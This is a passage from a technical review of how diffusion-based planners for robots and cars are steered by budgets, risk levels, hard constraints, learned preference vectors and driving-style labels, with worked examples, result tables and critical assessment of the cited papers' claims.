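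p_b(τ) ∝ p_ref(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β) if C(τ) ≤ b, and 0 otherwise

C(τ) is the total cost of the trip and b is the budget. If a share P of the reference planner's plans fits the budget, discarding the rest already produces a divergence of −log P from that planner. A designer who allows a divergence of at most 3 therefore needs at least about 5% of the reference plans to fit the budget. This requires some low-cost trips among the recorded ones, though the drivers need not have been careful.

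A sampler cannot follow the gradient of a probability that drops abruptly to zero. Lin and colleagues replace the drop with a slope, and guide the plan by

R(τ) − n · max(0, C(τ) − b)

While the half-finished plan is within the budget, TREBI's guidance steers it only toward higher reward. Once the plan exceeds the budget, guidance also steers it toward lower cost, weighting each unit of cost n times as heavily as a unit of reward. Raising n made TREBI keep to the budget better, up to a point. At n = 10,000, a simulated pendulum earned less reward and violated the budget more, because such a steep gradient disrupts the denoising.

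After each action, TREBI subtracts the actual cost from the budget and plans again with the remainder. If the car starts with 3 kWh and uses 1.2 kWh to climb a hill, the next plan can use up to 1.8 kWh.

Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a trip drawn from the target p_b costs no more than

b + Σ_t γ^t · M / √N(s_t, a_t)

N counts how often the recorded data contain that action in that state, M is a constant that depends on δ, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later costs count slightly less. If N is a hundred times larger, the possible excess falls to a tenth. The bound offers little practical protection because it covers the exact target, which guidance only approximates, and because a car is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so N is nearly always 0 or 1.

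Lin and colleagues also ran TREBI for ten days on a commercial advertising platform with tens of thousands of advertisers and widely varying budgets. Each advertiser set a minimum return on its spending, which it could change daily, and the system bid for advertising slots. This is one of the few tests in this field with settings from real customers. Although TREBI is designed to keep every trip within its limit, it missed the advertiser's target in 14.69% of cases. Four other methods missed it in 18.66% to 22.94% of cases, but two of them were at a disadvantage because they had been trained for a single average budget.

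### A risk level as a single dial

*MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) lets the user set a risk level Δ from 0, the most cautious, to 1, the most risk-tolerant. The planner needs recorded trips labelled with the same quantity, which is calculated by formula. Each moment of a trip has a cost that rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. The label is the CVaR of these costs, which is the average over the fraction of moments with the highest costs, rescaled across the dataset to lie between 0 and 1.

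The plain average cost would be a poor label because adding safe moments to a trip lowers it. If a trip has 20 moments, 16 with a cost of 0 and 4 with a cost of 5, its average cost is 1 and the average over the worst tenth is 5. Ten more zero-cost moments on an open road lower the plain average to 0.67. The worst-tenth average stays at 5, as it should, because the robot still passed just as close to the obstacle. However, if fewer than a tenth of the moments have a cost above zero, the printed formula gives the plain average, because the cut-off for the worst tenth falls to zero and every moment qualifies.

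MoMo uses an encoder ψ and a matrix A instead of diffusion. The encoder turns each state s into a list of numbers z = ψ(s), and A predicts from z where the robot will be somewhat later. Training pulls A·ψ(s) towards ψ(s₊) when s₊ is a later state of the same trip, and pushes it away from the encodings of states from other trips. After ideal training, the distance between A·ψ(s) and ψ(s₊) reflects how much more likely the robot is to reach s₊ from s than to be there in general.

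The dial changes both parts. A spot beside a wall is a natural waypoint for a bold robot and an unlikely one for a cautious robot, so the encoder has to place it differently for each. A small network reads Δ and supplies, for every layer of the encoder, a factor to multiply each internal value by and an amount to add. The matrix becomes

A_Δ = A_0 + U(Δ)·V(Δ)ᵀ

All risk levels share A_0. U and V are narrow matrices, so with 64 numbers per state and a width of 4, the correction takes 512 numbers instead of the 4,096 in a full matrix. Syed and colleagues argue that most of what the robot can do is the same at every risk level, and that changing the level should only change which moves it favours.

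A plan then follows from linear equations. Given the start z_0 and the goal, the most likely waypoints between them satisfy

(c/(c+1) · AᵀA + (c+1)/c · I) · z_j = A·z_{j−1} + Aᵀ·z_{j+1}

Here c is a training constant that limits the size of the encodings, and for large c both fractions are close to 1. Each waypoint depends only on its two neighbours, so the time to solve the system grows in proportion to the number of waypoints.

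A small example with large c shows what the matrix A does. The start is at (−1, 0), the goal is at (1, 0), and there is one waypoint between them. If A leaves every point unchanged, the waypoint is the midpoint, (0, 0). If A rotates points by 30 degrees, the same equation gives (0, −0.5), and the route bends away from the straight line. The dial can send a robot around an obstacle instead of past it by changing A and the encodings.

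MoMo turns each waypoint into a real position by looking up the recorded state with the nearest encoding, and a separate controller moves the agent from one waypoint to the next. Syed and colleagues found that the cost of the waypoints rose as they turned the dial up in all six environments they tested.

Δ measures risk only relative to the recorded trips. A value of 0.3 is a position between the safest and the riskiest of them, not a probability of collision. If every recorded driver was careful, even Δ = 1 gives a careful ride. Syed and colleagues also assume that nobody in the data took a risk without gaining efficiency. A driver who passed close to obstacles out of clumsiness would get the same label as a bold one, and MoMo would learn to reproduce that clumsy driving at high values of Δ.

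### Sampling with the worst outcomes in mind

MoMo averages over the worst moments of one trip, but a passenger may care more about the worst trips. Those are harder to account for, because whether a trip belongs to the worst 20% depends on all the other trips the planner might produce, and a sampler scores one plan at a time.

Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, solve this for a frozen diffusion model. Their objective mixes the average cost with the CVaR and adds the usual penalty for leaving the reference model:

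minimise (1 − r) · E[C] + r · CVaR_s[C] + β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The user chooses the worst share s and a risk aversion r between 0 and 1. The solution rests on a known identity, in which η is a threshold:

CVaR_s[C] = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / s }

For a fixed η, everything inside the braces is an average over single plans. The sampler can therefore use an adjusted cost for each plan:

C_η(τ) = (1 − r) · C(τ) + r · (η + max(0, C(τ) − η)/s)

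With r = 1, s = 0.2 and η = 10, a plan that costs 8 counts as 10 and a plan that costs 12 counts as 20. Reducing a plan's cost below the threshold η makes no difference, while each unit above it counts five times. The target distribution is p_ref(τ)·exp(−C_η(τ)/β). This is the shared target with a different rating, so existing samplers can be used. Liang and Yu prove that the best η minimises −β·log E[exp(−C_η/β)], where the expectation is over samples from the reference model. This function can have several local minima, so Liang and Yu add a small quadratic term to leave only one, then search for it by repeatedly discarding the third of the interval that cannot contain it.

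Their guarantee bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's output distribution and the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. With high probability, this distance stays below a sum of two terms. The first grows with the error in the threshold, and the second grows with the square root of the number of denoising steps and with the error of the value function, the network or formula that predicts from a noisy sample how costly the finished one will be. Both errors shrink with more training samples.

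The proof assumes bounded costs, a value function simple enough to learn exactly, and perfect sampling at every denoising step, whereas real samplers choose among a limited number of candidates. Its constants also grow very fast as the risk level focuses on rarer cases. For costs between 0 and 1, with β = 1 and r = 1, the formula multiplies the value function's error by 74 for the worst 20% of cases and by about 240 million for the worst 5%, before accounting for the number of steps. A total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in the rare cases that most worry a cautious user. It also doesn't limit the cost of any single plan.

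Liang and Yu tested the method on artificial data and on images, not on planners. On the artificial data, the average cost over the worst 20% of cases was 8.38 for the original model, 1.34 with ordinary cost-based sampling and 1.02 with the new method. The average over all cases also improved, from 0.71 to 0.59, although the objective does not guarantee this. Part of the gain may come from stronger steering, since costs above the threshold count five times. But the new method produced fewer bad outcomes at all four values of β they tried. For planners, they point to RS-Diffuser, in which a separate network predicts the CVaR from the noisy plan and the gradient of that prediction guides the denoising.

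### Hard constraints during denoising

Some limits apply at every moment, such as "do not touch the new barrier". Guidance can only discourage violations, so several methods correct the plan itself. The most direct method is projection, which replaces the plan after each denoising step with the nearest one that obeys the rule. Early in denoising, however, the plan is little more than noise, and its points are scattered across the map, including inside the barrier. These early violations are harmless because the agent executes only the final plan. Moving the points out of the barrier at this stage gives the noise predictor an input unlike those it was trained on.

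Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, therefore apply the constraint only to the finished plan that the sampler expects. Each step works as follows:

1. Denoise as usual and compute the estimate of the finished plan, τ̂_0.
2. Find the permitted plan τ̂* closest to that estimate. The designer can add a softer wish here, such as a short route.
3. Move the noisy plan by √ᾱ_k · (τ̂* − τ̂_0), so that it heads for the permitted plan, and continue.

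The factor √ᾱ_k is close to zero at the start of denoising, so the correction is small while the plan is very noisy and grows as the noise is removed.

They tested this in a maze with obstacles that were not in the training data. For two obstacle layouts, the table gives the success rate over 100 plans, the average number of violations, and the time per plan in seconds.

| Method | Broad: success | Violations | Seconds | Narrow: success | Violations | Seconds |
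|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | 0% | 45.9 | 0.3 | 0% | 103.9 | 0.3 |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 25.5 | 3.6 | 0% | 51.3 | 3.6 |
| Projection at every step | 22% | 42.0 | 46 | 78% | 37.3 | 113 |
| SafeDiffuser | 4% | 66.3 | 149 | 0% | 278.9 | 510 |
| DiRecT | 97% | 0.45 | 18 | 94% | 0.23 | 98 |

Giaretta and colleagues prove that the plan obeys the constraint whenever the last search for a permitted plan has a solution. This is true almost by definition, because the method returns that solution, though in practice the optimiser also has to find it. Any planner could get the same guarantee by repairing its plan once at the end. The earlier corrections help by producing a plan that needs little repair and still looks like the recorded ones. The guarantee covers only the plan, not how it is carried out. In the test, the ball had to follow each plan in the simulator, and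 some violations remained, perhaps because it didn't follow the plan exactly. DiRecT also takes 18 to 98 seconds per plan, which is far too slow for a moving car.

*P3* (Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz, 2026) does not use an optimiser. It keeps a population of plans, for example 16, and reweights and resamples them as Feynman–Kac correction does, but according to how much each plan violates the constraint. After each action, it shifts every plan forward by one step, adds some noise and denoises it again, as Diffuser can do to reuse a single plan. The robot then executes the first action of the plan with the smallest violation.

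Keeping the population of plans from one step to the next helps most when the only permitted route is one the planner rarely proposes. If the planner proposes that route once in a hundred attempts, it needs 69 fresh plans for a 50% chance of finding the route. But a plan already on the route usually stays there if the added noise is moderate. On a course with extra obstacles, the robot reached the goal without a violation in 99% of trials with 16 kept plans, 35% with 16 fresh plans at every step, and 6% with a single kept plan.

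The theory behind P3 assumes an idealised form of this noising and denoising, and it concerns the chance that a good plan survives. It gives no hard guarantee that the constraint will be met, because even the plan with the smallest violation may break it.

A safety proof for the denoising process may not cover the drive itself. SafeDiffuser uses a control barrier function, a formula that is positive in the safe region and must not shrink too fast as the system moves. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) points out that SafeDiffuser applies this rule between denoising steps rather than between moments of the drive, so its certificate covers the successive drafts of the plan but not the executed trajectory. *PC-Diffuser* proposes applying the rule over the time of the drive instead.

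A plan can also include motion that the vehicle can't perform. *Motion Planning with Model-Based Diffusion via Constraint Optimization and Adaptive Scheduling* (2026) notes that neither penalties nor projection strictly enforces the laws of motion. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) shows the consequence with a simulated point that has to trace a heart. Guidance on position alone produced a plan that closely matched the heart, but the point strayed far from the heart when it executed the planned controls. Enforcing the laws of motion during denoising made the executed path nearly match the plan.

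TREBI's running budget corrects for some of this by subtracting the energy the car actually used and limiting the rest of the trip to what remains. This does not work for a minimum distance from cyclists, because later caution cannot undo a violation.

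## Learning one person's preference from comparisons or a request

A planner can work with an energy limit of 3 kWh or a weight of 0.8 on speed, but few passengers could say which weight they want. They can usually pick the better of two rides, and they can say "I'm running late". That choice or remark then has to be converted into a preference setting.

### A vector fitted to a person's choices

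AlignDiff's attribute model was trained on 4,000 comparisons per robot and then works for every user, as long as the preference is on its list of attributes. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need a list. Its method fits a short vector of numbers, called a preference latent embedding, to one person's choices in up to 100 comparisons. The numbers don't correspond to named attributes, so the person never has to put the preference into words.

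The method has three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The planner, a version of Decision Diffuser, learns to denoise segments of recorded trajectories. For each segment, a small network reads the rest of the trajectory, transforms the state and action at every moment, averages the results over time and squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. This gives a vector z of 16 numbers, which the noise predictor receives as an extra input. Both networks train together on the usual loss, ‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k, z, k)‖², without any reward.
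2. **Fitting.** The planner's weights are now frozen. Two new vectors, z⁺ and z⁻, start at random values. Gradient descent adjusts z⁺ until the planner predicts the noise in the preferred segments as well as it can, and adjusts z⁻ in the same way for the rejected segments.
3. **Sampling.** Each denoising step uses the prediction for z⁺ and moves it slightly further from the prediction for z⁻:

ε' = ε_θ(τ_k, z⁺, k) + u · (ε_θ(τ_k, z⁺, k) − ε_θ(τ_k, z⁻, k))

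Classifier-free guidance then extrapolates from the unconditioned prediction towards ε'.

The small network does not receive the segment as input, so z cannot simply copy it. z has to encode what the segment shares with the rest of the trajectory, such as a gait or a typical speed, so similar trajectories get similar vectors.

Like steering, this method keeps the planner's weights fixed, but like fine-tuning, it requires further optimisation for each new person (5,000 updates in the main tests). The optimisation changes only 32 numbers, in two vectors of 16. Afterwards the vectors work like any other preference setting, and a car could store a pair for each member of a family. The numbers are unlabelled, so nobody can adjust speed directly. A passenger who is late on Monday and relaxed on Tuesday would need two pairs, each learned from its own set of comparisons.

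The fitting stage also ignores which segments were compared with each other. It pools all the preferred segments and, separately, all the rejected ones, so shuffling the pairs would not change the result. Suppose recorded speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a passenger always picks the slower of two random segments. The preferred segments then average 0.33, and a quarter of them are faster than 0.5 because they were paired with even faster ones. If z⁺ reproduces this mixture, the planner drives at 0.33 on average, although the passenger would have preferred 0.

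Pushing away from z⁻ only lowers the average to 0.327, because Ng and colleagues set u to 0.02. Classifier-free guidance has a larger effect, with a target distribution that averages 0.2 when ω = 3. A Bradley–Terry plan rating fitted to the same pairs would keep rising as the speed fell, so it would at least favour the slowest ride. The pooling is harmless for a passenger who likes a medium speed, because the preferred clips already cluster around it.

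### Tests with 10 to 100 comparisons

The main tests used three simulated robots (the hopper, the half-cheetah and the walker) with two datasets each. A program drew random pairs of segments and marked the one with the higher return as preferred, so no person's taste was involved. Ng and colleagues tried 10, 25, 50 and 100 pairs and compared their method with these alternatives:

- **Guided sampling** learns a plan rating from the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model and follows its gradient.
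- **Full DPO** fine-tunes all the planner's weights on the pairs.
- **LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each weight matrix W as it is and trains a correction B·A, where B and A are narrow matrices. With a width of 8, as here, the correction to a 256 × 256 matrix has 4,096 numbers instead of 65,536. The training itself again used preference pairs.

In Ng and colleagues' plots, their method did best throughout, and its lead grew as the number of comparisons fell. With few comparisons, the alternatives often did worse than the unadapted planner. LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning, and slightly better at 10 and 25 comparisons. Fifty comparisons were generally enough for the new method, although one of the hopper datasets needed 100.

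This is partly because ten comparisons can determine 32 numbers more reliably than the weights of a whole network. The test also suited the method. In the datasets that mix mediocre and expert runs, the vectors had already formed separate clusters for low, medium and high returns after pretraining, so a few comparisons were enough to pick the right one. A personal taste, such as a dislike of sudden braking, may not correspond to any cluster.

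All the methods did best after about 5,000 updates. The fine-tuned planners then declined steadily, and rapidly after 30,000 updates. Ng and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned planners had moved too far from the pretrained one. Their own method and guided sampling each dropped a little and then held steady. This stability is useful in practice, because a designer with 50 comparisons from one passenger has little data to spare for choosing when to stop training. But Ng and colleagues mention only one setting for the DPO penalty that keeps the planner near its starting point, and a stronger penalty might have slowed the decline.

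Only the last experiment involved human preferences. Ng and colleagues pretrained a planner on 750 walker episodes that all earned high rewards but differed in gait. Three people then compared 100 pairs each and wrote down what they were looking for. One wanted the back leg to swing up high with the body leaning forward, another wanted an upright body with the rear leg at 45 degrees, and the third wanted gentle hopping with moderately fast strides. AlignDiff's five walker attributes could not express the second preference.

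Each of the three participants then saw motions from the new method and the two best alternatives, and picked the one that best matched their preference. The new method received the vast majority of the votes. However, the organisers had asked participants to choose consistently, which ordinary passengers may not do. They call the result an initial indication and plan to survey more people.

### Matching a sentence to a stored instruction

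Comparisons take time, and a passenger who has just got into the car would rather say what they want. AlignDiff's language interface matches the request to the closest instruction in a stored list. Dong and colleagues measure closeness with Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together.

The interface matches a request to the nearest instruction on its list, so "no rush today" might match "move more slowly" although the two share no words. But it will apply the nearest instruction even when none fits. If a passenger who wants fewer jolts says "mind my back" and the list has nothing about jolts, the interface will still change something else.

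In one demonstration, an instructor adjusted the walking robot's speed, torso height and stride length as it moved, and the robot crossed gaps and got past obstacles that were not in its training data. The instructor could see what lay ahead and knew which adjustments would help, whereas a passenger's request gives the planner much less information.

### Four driving heads and a language model

A large language model can interpret a request that doesn't resemble any on a list. The M-Diffusion Planner in *Drive As You Like* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses one to read the passenger's request and pick one of four strategies: base, aggressive, conservative or comfortable. For example, it picks the aggressive strategy for "I am running late for work". The language model runs at the start of a trip and when the passenger's wishes change, so it doesn't slow down the denoising.

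Each strategy has its own output layer, or head, on top of a shared diffusion planner. Fan and colleagues prepared the heads in advance:

1. Train one planner to imitate recorded driving, and start all the heads as copies of its output layer.
2. Choose a style and write a reward for it, as a weighted sum of average speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and following distance.
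3. Draw a group of plans for the same traffic scene and compute their rewards. Subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2.
4. Adjust that one head to make plans with positive values more probable and the others less so, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained planner.

This is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. It requires estimating how much an update changes a plan's probability, which is impractical to compute exactly for a diffusion model. Fan and colleagues approximate this change by fitting one normal distribution to plans from the old head and another to plans from the new head.

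They tested the two parts separately. On 1,000 requests with a known correct strategy, three language models chose correctly 96.9% to 97.6% of the time, so each sent roughly 24 to 31 requests to the wrong head. They then tested the heads' driving in recorded traffic scenes. The last two columns give results on two sets of scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark that scores simulated drives from 0 to 100. In these scenes, the car's moves affect what it faces next, but the other cars repeat their recorded motion.

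| Head | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) | Collisions | nuPlan Val14 | nuPlan Test14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.59 | 1.97 | 2.66 | 0.85% | 88.73 | 87.21 |
| Aggressive | 12.50 | 2.31 | 2.43 | 1.20% | 82.63 | 74.26 |
| Conservative | 9.57 | 1.80 | 2.58 | 0.90% | 85.51 | 76.02 |
| Comfortable | 11.03 | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.10% | 88.72 | 81.25 |

As intended, the aggressive head is the fastest, the conservative head is the slowest, and the comfortable head has the least jerk. But the conservative head is no safer than the base. Over 2,000 scenes, the collision rates correspond to 18 collisions for the conservative head, 17 for the base and 24 for the aggressive head. Differences this small may be due to chance, so a cautious passenger has no reason, based on this test, to expect fewer collisions. The comfortable head also drives faster than the base, which a passenger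 who asked for comfort might not expect.

The conservative and aggressive heads lose 11 and 13 points on nuPlan's Test14. Fan and colleagues describe the loss in nuPlan performance as slight, which is fair for the comfortable head on Val14 but not for these two.

A separate experiment shows how the loss builds up during training. It used two rewards for the conservative style. One directly rewarded low speed and gentle acceleration. The other, which Fan and colleagues call implicit, combined these aims with safety, smoothness and efficiency. At the start of training, the planner averaged 5.02 m/s and scored 93.3 on nuPlan.

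| Reward and training time | Average speed (m/s) | nuPlan result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 3 epochs | 4.68 | 91.4 |
| Direct, 20 epochs | 4.06 | 62.1 |
| Implicit, 3 epochs | 4.96 | 92.7 |
| Implicit, 20 epochs | 4.94 | 78.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that direct rewards change behaviour more and harm driving more, which holds for equal training time. But for a given change in speed, the direct reward harms driving less. After three epochs, it had slowed the car by 7% and lowered driving performance by 2 points, whereas the implicit reward took 20 epochs to slow the car by 2% and lowered performance by 15 points. Stopping early seems to matter more here than mixing in other aims.

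### Aggressive, normal and conservative driving

To compare planners that drive in different styles, researchers need recordings with style labels. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels nearly 30,000 recorded driving scenes from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. One proposed label for each scene came from rules about speed, acceleration and distance to other road users, adjusted to the type of road. The other came from a vision-language model that answered questions about the video, such as whether the car was merging assertively.

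A scene counts as aggressive if either source labels it aggressive, as conservative only if both label it conservative, and otherwise as normal. People checked the borderline cases. Nobody asked the drivers what they had wanted, so the labels describe how a scene looked from outside.

The benchmark also tightens its limits on acceleration and jerk by 20% for conservative driving and relaxes them by 20% for aggressive driving. It varies the expected progress and the acceptable time to collision with the driving style too, but the standards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road are the same for all styles.

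*Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SDD Planner for this task. The planner combines two methods from earlier sections. The noise predictor receives the style as an input, and guidance adds a gradient from two penalties during denoising. One penalty grows as the car nears an obstacle, and the other grows with the difference between the planned speed and the style's target speed, which for aggressive driving is 1.1 times the speed limit.

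The weight on the collision penalty rises when an obstacle is near and approaching fast, and the weight on the speed penalty rises when the actual speed is far from the target. Fixing the weights at 0.6 for collisions and 0.4 for speed lowered the planner's nuPlan score from 91.8 to 80.7. Guidance is five times as strong at the start of denoising as at the end. Early guidance also worked best in Wang and colleagues' block-picking tests.

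The table compares SDD with DiffusionDrive-Style, a simpler planner that Hao and colleagues built for their benchmark. DiffusionDrive-Style receives the style as three digits, one of which is 1, and uses no guidance. "Matching" means the planner received each scene's own label. The other rows use one style for every scene. Higher is better in all columns.

| Planner and style | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | Overall |
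|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDD, matching | 97.81 | 93.50 | 92.79 | 99.87 | 84.79 | 84.23 |
| SDD, aggressive | 97.34 | 92.95 | 91.86 | 99.50 | 84.11 | 82.92 |
| SDD, normal | 97.65 | 93.30 | 92.11 | 99.71 | 84.19 | 83.32 |
| SDD, conservative | 98.26 | 93.45 | 94.99 | 99.86 | 81.53 | 83.91 |
| DiffusionDrive-Style, matching | 97.81 | 93.45 | 92.81 | 99.85 | 84.84 | 84.10 |
| DiffusionDrive-Style, aggressive | 97.38 | 93.20 | 92.01 | 99.62 | 84.01 | 83.04 |
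| DiffusionDrive-Style, normal | 97.66 | 93.32 | 92.16 | 99.83 | 84.21 | 83.52 |
| DiffusionDrive-Style, conservative | 98.23 | 93.59 | 94.98 | 99.87 | 81.36 | 83.90 |

As a passenger would expect, conservative driving scores about 3 points lower than normal driving on progress but 3 points higher on time to collision, with slightly fewer collisions. Aggressive driving is harder to justify on these figures because it does worse than normal driving in every column, including progress, though comfort hardly varies between styles. The benchmark measures progress against a target, so the aggressive car may still have covered more ground, but the table doesn't show that its passenger would arrive sooner.

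Pei and colleagues report a gain of 3.9% over the strongest baseline, but the difference is actually 3.9 points, and none of the baselines in their comparison receives a style. They leave out DiffusionDrive-Style, which comes within 0.13 points of SDD overall and within 0.25 points in every other cell of the table. On this benchmark, SDD's extra guidance brings almost no visible benefit over DiffusionDrive-Style.

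The overall score is also a poor measure of whether a planner follows the requested style. SDD scores 84.23 with the matching style and 83.91 when it always drives conservatively, so a planner that ignored every request and drove conservatively would lose only 0.32 points. Hao and colleagues take the advantage of matching styles as support for their labels, but in their own results matching styles score only 0.20 points higher than constant conservative driving.

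Pei and colleagues also ran a compressed version of SDD on a real car, where it took 93 milliseconds per plan. In the conservative style, the car waited for an oncoming vehicle and then steered around a pedestrian. In the aggressive style, it changed two lanes in one movement to reach a turning lane. They tested each style in a different situation, so these runs show that the car can execute the plans but don't measure how much the style changes them.

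### What a few styles leave out

A driving style combines things that a passenger may want separately. Someone who is late wants to arrive sooner, but has not asked for smaller gaps to other cars or a target speed above the legal limit. None of the four strategies suits a passenger who is late and has a cake on the back seat. The language model must choose between the aggressive head, which is fast, and the comfortable head, which is smooth, so it can meet only half of the request. Preference weights or attribute levels could express both halves, though the planner would still need data on fast, smooth driving.

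The strength of a preference is also lost. "We might be five minutes late" and "I'm about to miss my flight" both select the aggressive head, so the car drives the same way in either case. The language model's 97% accuracy does not reflect this loss, because the test checks only whether the model chose the right one of the four strategies. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a discrete label oversimplifies driving style, which depends on context.

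The StyleDrive labels may describe the traffic more than the driver. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined them and found that in 77.5% of the conservative scenes the car was moving at less than 2 m/s. A car stopped at a red light looks cautious whoever is driving. With road and traffic conditions accounted for, the label explained only 3.7% of the variation in how harshly people accelerated and braked. A planner that learns from such labels may associate "conservative" with queues and red lights.

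For comparison, the driver's identity explained 23.2% of the variation among 16 drivers. But 15 of these were planning programs, and programs with different designs may well differ more than people do.

A short list of styles still has advantages. Hao and colleagues tried finer levels of style and found that the labels became ambiguous or overlapped. A designer can also test each of four heads on thousands of scenes before any passenger uses it, which would be impossible for every combination of continuous settings. TrajHF, which fine-tunes a planner on human feedback, doesn't need the list but can't switch styles instantly.

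Zheng and colleagues instead propose letting the user set the strength of small LoRA corrections, which they trained to make one shared planner imitate six existing driving programs. On their harshness scale, where 0 represents the recorded human drivers, the planner scores 0.47 without any correction and 3.24 with the most aggressive correction at full strength. Harshness rises unevenly between these two settings. The first quarter of the strength range adds only 0.06, while the third quarter adds 1.28.

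Blends are also uneven. The most aggressive correction was mixed with a gentle one that reaches 0.05 on its own, in a 60/40 split. If the effects averaged, the result would be about 1.96, but it was 2.66, so a passenger who asks for a little more than half of the aggressive style gets most of it. The passenger also has to choose among the habits of six driving programs, and none of those habits came from a person's description of the ride they wanted.

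## Steering compared with fine-tuning: quality, cost and speed

The steering methods in the earlier sections differ in what a designer must train beforehand and in how much work it takes to add a new objective.

| Method | Trained in advance | What changes with the preference | What a new objective requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance, as in Diffuser and TREBI | Reference planner, usually with a network that rates plans | The rating, or a budget within it | A formula or a new rating network |
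| Selection | Reference planner, and a rating network if there is no formula | Which finished plan the agent executes | A formula or a new rating network |
| Constraint correction, as in DiRecT | Reference planner | The constraint | A formula for the constraint |
| AlignDiff | Attribute model, and a planner that takes attribute levels | Levels and mask | New comparisons, new labels and retraining |
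| MODULI | Planner that takes weights and returns | Preference weights | Labelled recordings and retraining |
| CDT | Transformer that takes a target return and a cost limit | Cost limit | New cost labels and retraining |
| MoMo | Encoder and matrix that take a risk level | Risk level | New risk labels and retraining |
| TORA | Reference planner and one copy per objective | Weights in the sum of predictions | One more copy |
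| M-Diffusion Planner | Shared planner and one head per style | The head in use | A new reward and one more head |
| Preference latent embedding | Planner that takes a vector of 16 numbers | Two vectors fitted to a person's choices | New comparisons from that person |
| Fine-tuning | Reference planner | The planner's weights | Another round of training |

Steering does not always reduce quality. Ng and colleagues' fitted vectors outperformed fine-tuning with DPO or LoRA when at most 100 comparisons were available, and Diffusion Blend nearly matched image models fine-tuned separately for each weighting. Evidence on planners and robot policies is more recent.

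### The same preference, steered and trained in

*DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) uses one preference to steer a frozen planner, then fine-tunes a copy of the planner on the same preference. It starts from Lu and colleagues' planner, which proposes a sequence of states and leaves the choice of action to an inverse dynamics model. That model outputs a single action in Decision Diffuser, but here it is a diffusion model that outputs a distribution over actions, because several actions may lead to nearly the same next state. For example, a car can reach the same spot in two seconds by accelerating early or late.

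Three distributions over the action a matter, where s is the current state and g the next state in the plan:

- p_I(a | s, g) is how often recorded agents took a on their way from s to g.
- p_B(a | s) is how often they took a in state s, wherever they went next.
- p_Q(a | s) is how often a separate diffusion policy takes a. Its training favours actions for which a critic predicts a high future reward.

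An and Zhou want the planner to choose its actions from

p*(a | s, g) ∝ p_I(a | s, g) · (p_Q(a | s) / p_B(a | s))^(1/β)

This is the shared target again, with p_I as the reference and log(p_Q/p_B) as the reward. By Bayes' rule, p_I is proportional to p_B times the chance that the action leads to g. When β = 1, dividing by p_B cancels that factor and leaves the chance of reaching g times the value-trained policy's probability of taking the action.

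Suppose drivers who reached the planned spot accelerated early 30% of the time and late 70%. In that state, the value-trained policy accelerates early twice as often as the recorded drivers and late half as often. With β = 1, the two options get weights of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the car accelerates early 63% of the time. With β = 2, it accelerates early 46% of the time.

The "preference" in this work is therefore for one policy's actions over another's. A reward function lies behind it, and no person expressed it.

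The steered version, DPDP-inf, combines three noise predictions for the same half-finished action:

ε̂ = ε_I + (1/β) · (ε_Q − ε_B)

Like TORA's sum, this is exact only for finished samples. So after each denoising step except the last, DPDP-inf makes a Langevin correction, a small random move towards the distribution that the combined prediction describes.

DPDP-ft, the fine-tuned version, is a copy of the inverse dynamics model trained with DPO. In each training pair, the preferred action comes from the value-trained policy and the rejected one from p_B. The critic may rate the rejected action higher, because the labels depend only on which policy produced each action. An extra imitation loss keeps the copy close to the original. After 200,000 gradient steps, the copy works without the value-trained policy or any corrections.

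| Benchmark | Planner alone | Value-trained policy alone | DPDP-inf, steered | DPDP-ft, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 159.5 | 158.2 | 168.9 | 167.4 |
| AntMaze | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Locomotion | 83.4 | 88.8 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Fine-tuning clearly beats steering only on AntMaze, and that lead comes from one of the four mazes. In that maze, fine-tuning raised the score from 79.5 to 92.8, while steering lowered it to 78.0. In the other three, steering gained 2.1 points on average and fine-tuning gained 1.6. On locomotion tasks, which have no distant goal to plan for, the value-trained policy did better without a planner than either the steered or the fine-tuned version did with one.

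The AntMaze results also show that the error in combined noise predictions can affect planning. Without corrections, the steered planner averaged 79.2, below the planner it was meant to improve. One correction per step raised the average to 82.4, but three lowered it to 73.0, which An and Zhou describe as over-correction. On the other two benchmarks, a single correction changed the average by at most 0.4 points.

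They also tried selection, in which the critic chose among 16 actions from the inverse dynamics model. It averaged 163.0 on Maze2D, better than the planner alone but below both versions of DPDP.

The two versions differ most when someone wants a different β. DPDP-inf can use the new value at the next action, while DPDP-ft needs another training run, which can turn out badly. On one half-cheetah task, DPDP-ft scored 92.0 when trained for β = 1 but 77.9 when trained for β = 2, while DPDP-inf scored 94.6 at both settings. An and Zhou attribute the lower score at β = 2 to variation in training rather than to β.

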